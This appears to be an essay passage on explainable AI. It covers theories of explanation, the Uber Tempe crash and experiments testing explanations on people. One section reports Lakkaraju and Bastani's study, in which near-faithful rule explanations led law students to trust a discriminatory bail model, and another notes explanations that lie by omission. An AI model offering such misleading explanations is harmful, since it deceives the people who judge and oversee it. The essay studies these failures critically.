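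Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true account that somebody could give. Hempel's laws had to be general, whereas a network's weights are facts about one particular object. Salmon's causal processes were physical, and Páez thinks that describing numbers as signals passing between artificial neurons is only an analogy.

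Páez also argues that nobody can check which parameters a network is using, because a great many settings would fit the training data equally well. This argument fails because developers who have the finished network can open the file and read its parameters, even if the data alone doesn't determine them. Páez is more convincing in saying that those numbers are hard to relate to the inputs, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. But this is a weaker reason for pessimism now that researchers have learned to identify what many individual neurons do.

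The dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because Páez proposes that the field should aim at understanding and judge it by what people can do with it. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different, and can perhaps repair the system, improve it or exploit its weaknesses. By this standard, Uber's engineers understood the fault in the tracking software, whatever they knew about the classifications. Erasmus and colleagues could still say that a full explanation of the classifications existed, but the engineers didn't need it for this repair.

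Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, also accepts that there are many notions of explanation and ways of making machine learning interpretable, but warns that the two don't match up in any simple way. Räz proposes classifying a request by what the person wants explained and, separately, by what the answer draws on. Two people asking about the same output may get different answers, one based on the inputs and the other on the model's structure and training.

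Affected people may have no interest in a model's inner workings for their own sake, but Räz points out that an answer about its outputs may still have to draw on them. A Tempe resident who asks why the car didn't brake should be told about the one-second delay, even though they aren't asking how the software works in general. Someone who could only watch the cars from the pavement might have noticed that they braked late, but wouldn't have learned that Uber had planned it. This corrects Zhou and Danks's claim that only engineers need to know what happens inside, but only slightly, because Uber could have disclosed the delay in a sentence and kept its code secret.

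### Does each group just need more than the last?

Zhou and Danks write that moving from affected people to users to engineers largely means providing "increasingly more information", but they add that the three kinds of explanation don't form a hierarchy. If they did, the engineers' explanation would contain the users', which would contain the one for affected people, and a company could write the longest version and delete whatever a given reader didn't need.

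Zhou and Danks acknowledge that knowing what a system is for doesn't reveal every change that would affect its behaviour, though they expect that it ordinarily reveals almost all of them. The Tempe crash was an exception. Even an operator who perfectly understood the system's purpose could not have inferred that the car would lose track of a pedestrian whenever it reclassified her, because nobody had wanted that. Such exceptions will come up often, since people tend to ask for explanations when a system has done something unintended.

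The engineers' explanation comes closer to containing the one for affected people. Räz observes that a complete account of how a model turns inputs into outputs implies what the model would have done with any other input. But a record of one event covers only the inputs that occurred, which is why Volvo and Uber had to run simulations to find out what else could have happened.

Engineers also can't tell a system's purpose from its code alone. The code for Uber's delay would look the same whether the company had added it to prevent false alarms or to give passengers a smoother ride. An engineer who didn't know the reason might have deleted the delay and caused cars to brake unnecessarily. Uber's engineers knew the reason, so they shortened the delay in stages and checked for false alarms before removing it. They found no increase, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph.

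So engineers generally need the most information, but some of what users need has to come from another source. A company might still hope to write one short explanation for everyone:

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for a second to let the operator take over, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency stops.

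This combines all three kinds of explanation, and everything in it is true. A resident could use it to decide whom to complain to. An operator in another car would learn not to rely on the software in an emergency, but she still wouldn't know on which roads or in what weather she could use it. An engineer would need the braking limits, the code and the sensor data to repair anything, and a version that included those would be useless to the resident.

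Räz notes that a shortened version of an expert's explanation can mislead other readers through what it leaves out, but listing every omission would bring back the overload that the short version was meant to avoid. Räz suggests that an expert could instead tell each reader about the omissions that matter for that reader's goals, which takes more work than giving everyone the same text.

Similarly, the NTSB published one report on the crash but addressed its six recommendations to four bodies, according to what each could change. It asked Arizona to make companies apply before testing self-driving cars, and Uber to finish setting up a system for managing safety.

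## Checking that an explanation helps and does not mislead

An explanation written for a particular reader can still fail, and the reader may not notice. The householder might be told that the delivery robot would not have stopped for a 0.4 m bin, find this clear, buy one, and then see the robot stop for it from farther away. She would feel she understood the robot but still be unable to get it past her bin.

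Zhou and Danks call a person's feeling that she understands "descriptive" intelligibility, because it describes what she believes about her own understanding. They focus on "normative" intelligibility, which depends on whether she has the understanding her goals require. Researchers often measure only the feeling, by asking people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying.

A person can also understand a system without being able to put that understanding into words. After several months, a dispatcher might send robots only down suitable streets yet be unable to say how she chooses them. Zhou and Danks count the robots as intelligible to her. She would fail a questionnaire that asked her to list the right conditions despite understanding the robots, so a good test also measures what people do.

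### A test for each group

Affected people should be able to predict how a change would alter the outcome. The householder could look at ten pictures of bins, each marked with a height and a distance, and say whether the robot would stop. Someone who guessed would get at least eight right about 5% of the time:

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.055

Eight right answers from one householder are modest evidence, but an average of eight from 30 householders would be strong evidence. The householder should then choose a bin herself, and the tester should put it in front of the robot. With a loan applicant, the tester should ask what she would change before applying again, then rerun the lender's system with those changes.

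Users should be able to decide when to rely on the system, so their test has to include cases in which the system is wrong. Suppose a border officer reviews 20 decisions by a face recognition gate, 16 of which are right. If she accepts all 20, she scores 80% without understanding anything. The tester should report separately how many of the 16 right decisions she accepted and how many of the four wrong ones she overruled.

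An explanation for engineers should help them find a fault and repair it. A tester could prepare three delivery robots that stop for the same bins, one because of a tilted sensor, one because its software adds 8 cm per metre and one because of a deliberate safety margin. An engineer who guessed the cause at random would be right a third of the time, so the tester needs several such sets. After each repair, the robot should pass new tests and still pass the ones it passed before.

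All three tests need a comparison group that gets no explanation, because people may already know enough to do well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. In one, they judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether texts were positive or negative. Nearly all the explanations in that experiment added little useful information to what people were already using, and they didn't help. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

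Many developers of explanation methods don't test them on people. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual methods. Fewer than 20% of those papers tested how people understood the explanations.

### Rating explanations of a car's behaviour

In one of the larger experiments on which explanations people prefer, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, 2025) showed 54 people in the United States short overhead animations of traffic. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenarios. In one scenario, a blue car slows for a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

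Gyevnar and colleagues told participants where the blue car was going and asked them to write four answers about each scenario. One was a plain description of what the car did. The researchers call the other three teleological (why the car took these actions rather than different ones to reach its goal), mechanistic (how the scenario influenced the car) and counterfactual (what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently). After discarding unusable answers, they had 986 answers of these three kinds.

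Another 382 people rated the explanations. Each rated 13 explanations of a single scenario, and each explanation received five to seven ratings. People who found an explanation satisfying usually also found it complete and detailed enough, so the researchers averaged these three ratings into one quality score. They also asked whether the explanation helped the rater judge when to trust the car. The table gives the estimated advantage over counterfactual explanations, with 95% confidence intervals.

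| Kind of explanation | Advantage in quality | Advantage in trust |
|---|---|---|
| By goals (teleological) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| By causes (mechanistic) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

The advantage in quality is small but reliable, and fairly consistent across the 14 scenarios. The evidence on trust is weak, and the interval for explanations by goals includes zero.

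People rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality and trust better than which question the writer had answered, or anything else the researchers measured. It held even for answers to the questions about causes and counterfactuals.

Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) contained at least two kinds of explanation. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% included phrases about purpose, such as "to let". The experiment therefore compares answers to different questions rather than pure examples of each kind.

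Gyevnar and colleagues also told half the writers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a "car". This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much they seemed to be about goals. The researchers conclude that people readily take Dennett's intentional stance towards a self-driving car. But the questions used to score quality described the car as self-driving to every rater. The result is good evidence that people write much the same explanations for both kinds of car, but it doesn't show that they would rate an explanation of a human driver the same way.

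The raters in this experiment didn't have to act on the explanations, for example by predicting what the car would do next or deciding whether to cross in front of it. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that explanations referring to goals may be more satisfying without being more useful.

The three kinds of explanation also differ from Zhou and Danks's categories. Their "mechanistic" explanations were about outside influences such as pedestrians, other cars and traffic laws. The people who wrote them had seen only an animation and knew nothing about any car's software, so their answers were not causal-process explanations, and the ratings don't show what an engineer needs. "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" is also not a full functional explanation, because it leaves out the conditions in which the car can be relied on to stop.

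The counterfactual answers were at a disadvantage because their writers had to imagine the car doing something else, even if it was not the best thing to do, while raters judged the answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. One writer said the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people walking, and raters gave this answer an average of 2.13 out of 5. Another wrote that without pedestrians the car could have sped up at once instead of stopping at the crossing. This is a proper difference-making explanation, and it averaged 4.33.

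### Preferring an explanation and learning from it

With a simpler system, Celar and Byrne found the opposite preference. Participants read decisions by an invented app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used their weight, their gender, how much they had drunk, over how long, and whether they had eaten. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that a man named Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, such as that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.

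In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but those who read counterfactual explanations predicted no better than those who read causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues mistakenly cite this work as an example of counterfactuals improving people's predictions.

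Other participants used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It used the same rule and numbers, but with unfamiliar technical labels. Participants correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about alcohol but only 56% of those about chemicals, and random guessing would have given 50%. There was no group without explanations, so even the 66% may be due more to what people already knew about alcohol than to the explanations.

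In a second experiment, another 173 people imagined that the details in each new case were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Here counterfactual explanations did help more than causal ones, measured by how often people's decisions agreed with the app's. But they did better in only eight of the 16 cases, while causal explanations did better in six.

The pattern seems to depend on which explanation mentioned the danger. Only the counterfactual explanation mentioned being over the limit when the person was under it, and only the causal explanation did when the person was over it. People decided better after reading the explanation that mentioned the danger. Someone writing a warning could therefore always name the danger, in either kind of explanation.

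Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less alcohol supposedly put people over the limit. Participants who read about alcohol noticed that something was wrong, rated the explanations as unhelpful, and agreed with the app only 42–43% of the time. Those who read about chemicals rated the reversed explanations as more helpful and agreed with the app about half the time. The preference for counterfactuals disappeared in both groups. An app that is always wrong is an extreme case, but the result is a good reason not to rely on newcomers' ratings to judge whether an explanation is correct.

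The two preferences may differ because people think of a car in traffic as an agent with goals, whereas an alcohol limit is just a rule. They may also differ because Celar and Byrne's counterfactuals all named a relevant change that would have reversed the decision, while Gyevnar and colleagues' writers could imagine almost anything. Finding out which matters more would require carefully matched explanations of the same car.

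In both studies, the "causal" explanations cited inputs or surroundings. For example, "He was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach" cites an input that made a difference, as does its counterfactual version. So neither preference is evidence for or against causal-process explanation.

### Messages that affected how people drove

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, measured what people did after hearing an explanation. They put 64 students in a driving simulator whose car braked by itself for obstacles such as jaywalkers or debris. About a second before it braked, some drivers heard "Car is braking", some heard "Obstacle ahead", some heard both facts in one sentence, and some heard nothing.

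Drivers who heard only that the car was braking drifted over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both pieces of information did so 1.06 times, the fewest of the four groups. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it didn't control.

The combined message went with the safest driving, but it also made drivers feel worst. They preferred to hear only about the obstacle. If the researchers had relied on a satisfaction survey, they would have rejected the combined message.

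The evidence for this is fairly thin. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a difference in only one. If the six were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. All the participants were students in a simulator. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, adds two experiments in a car on public roads, with messages on a screen. Drivers again wanted to know what the car was about to do, but too much information overwhelmed them.

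### When no explanation does just as well

One way to avoid overloading people is to leave out details that their question doesn't call for. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with better coffee was out and that the agent preferred the kitchen to a shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

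Winikoff tested explanations on people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some got full explanations, some got shorter contrastive ones and some got none. After removing careless and inconsistent responses, Winikoff analysed 104 people's answers about six scenarios.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which was probably what readers wanted to know. Asking people what they had expected the robot to do instead would help to avoid this.

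People who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people who read full ones. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none.

Winikoff suspects that long explanations put people off. Winikoff also treats higher trust as a success, because the systems were trustworthy. Trust is a poor measure when a system's quality is unknown. An explanation that makes people doubt a bad decision has worked, even though a survey would show lower trust.

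### Can a false explanation help?

Long, accurate explanations can overwhelm people, which makes it tempting to offer simpler ones that aren't quite true. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software that detects fake reviews, describes this as a dilemma. Explanations that follow the model closely may be useless to their recipients, while ones that people find natural may have little to do with what the model did.

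Zhou and Danks accept that a false statement can sometimes make a system more intelligible. Suppose the delivery robot, with its sensor now repaired, moves to a depot where only adults work. The manager believes that it recognises people and stops for them. It detects only height, but adults are taller than 0.8 m, so she makes the same decisions as someone who knows the truth. Her belief is also easier to remember than a rule about height and time. Zhou and Danks recommend the truth as the default, but they argue that a false belief does no harm if it leads to wrong predictions only in conditions the user never meets, and that it may help if it fits her expectations better.

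Many false assumptions are useful in science. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) defends such deliberate distortions, called idealisations, and looks for what separates good ones from deceptive ones. On the theory Sullivan adopts, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to what we want to explain. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring them makes the important factors easier to see. At high pressure the interactions do matter, and physicists use a different law.

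Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the institute treated pollution from roads as spreading only 5 km, while pollution from farms could travel much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the limit. Here the distortion affected a question that people wanted to use the model to settle.

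Whether a distortion matters also depends on the reader. Sullivan gives the example of the London Underground map, where the lines are much straighter than the real tunnels. This doesn't matter to a passenger choosing where to change trains, but an engineer planning to dig nearby needs the tunnels' real positions.

Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference talk, defends explanations that misrepresent a model in order to help people understand it. Sullivan agrees that an explanation can be false without being bad, but finds that the leading methods often distort things that matter. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method for scoring the importance of inputs agreed with the model in just under 85% of cases, so someone who used it to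 predict the model's decisions would be wrong just over 15% of the time.

Some philosophers object that the false part of an idealisation adds only convenience, and that any understanding comes from the true part. The depot manager's belief is useful because she is right that the robot stops for the people she usually sees. If a worker trips and lies on the floor, the false part of her belief becomes dangerous, because the robot won't stop for him. Zhou and Danks's condition is hard to meet, since whoever simplifies the explanation must know in advance everything the user will encounter.

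The manager didn't need a falsehood, because "It stops for adults who are standing up" is true and just as easy to remember. Many simplifications likewise leave out detail without putting anything false in its place.

An explanation can still deceive by leaving things out. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on systems that explain their plans, notes that a system that gives the shortest possible explanation may be lying by omission if it relies on the listener's false beliefs. The book reserves the word "lies" for information the system knows to be false. That distinction is useful for assigning blame, but the listener can make the same mistake in either case.

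### A misleading explanation that was 98% accurate

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built an explanation to win trust for a bad model. Their subject was bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant can safely go free until trial. They first asked 47 law students which facts a program should and shouldn't use to predict this. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the program to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

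The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted it to use. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated the model, each agreeing with it in at least 97% of test cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

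| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so these percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the rules showed correlations rather than causes.

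An explanation can match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still name the wrong factors, because factors are often correlated. Suppose everyone in a lender's records who lives in the north of a city belongs to one ethnic group, and everyone in the south belongs to another. A model that refuses the first group will make the same decisions on those records as a rule that refuses people from the north. Only an intervention, such as changing the ethnicity in an application but not the address, would show which factor the model uses.

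Zhou and Danks could accept all this. The students wanted to keep a discriminatory model out of court, so an explanation that led them to approve one failed by Zhou and Danks's standard. But the experiment shows how hard it is for the people who receive an explanation to apply that standard themselves. The students who were fooled had no way of knowing it, and would have said in a survey that they were satisfied.

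Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model's behaviour, for example by asking how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result favours letting people ask their own questions over giving them a single finished explanation.

### Which simplifications are safe for whom

A simplified explanation is safe for a person if it would lead her to the same decisions as the full one in every situation she could reasonably face, including rare ones where a mistake would be serious, such as a worker lying on the depot floor. To check this, the writer lists the decisions the person has to make and compares what she would do with each version. Wherever her decisions would differ, the writer must restore the missing detail.

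| Group | Usually safe to simplify | Not safe to distort or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The internal steps, and exact figures if the rounded advice still works | Which factors made the difference, and whether changing one is enough |
| Users | How the system works inside | What its output means, and the conditions in which it fails |
| Engineers | Parts that can't affect the fault or the repair | The steps that led to the behaviour, and whether an account of them is measured or approximate |

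The direction of rounding can matter more than its size. The robot with the tilted sensor never stopped for a bin of 32 cm or lower, so telling the householder to keep her bin under 30 cm is inaccurate but safe. A limit of 34 cm is no less accurate, but the robot would stop for a 34 cm bin that it saw from between 5.75 and 6 m away.

Experts can make good use of approximations that would mislead other people. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard a simplified model as a kit from which trained professionals can build their own explanations. These professionals can use it to explore what-if questions and learn where the real system is likely to break. Someone without that training may mistake the simplified model for the real one. An engineer can therefore use an approximation to decide where to look for a fault, provided it is labelled as an approximation,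 but should confirm the fault in the system itself.

People who want to contest a decision need a stricter version of the rule. If a lender refuses an applicant, a substitute that only predicts the lender's answers could hide the factor she would object to. In the EU, she is also entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data. A company that benefits if she doesn't complain shouldn't be the only judge of which details are irrelevant to her. Someone independent who can query the system should check the short explanation against the system.

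A simplification can also stop being safe when the system changes. A dispatcher who had learned from tests that the delivery robot stops for small children would be wrong once the technician straightened its sensor. Whoever repairs or updates a system should repeat the tests behind its short explanations and tell anyone still relying on the old ones.
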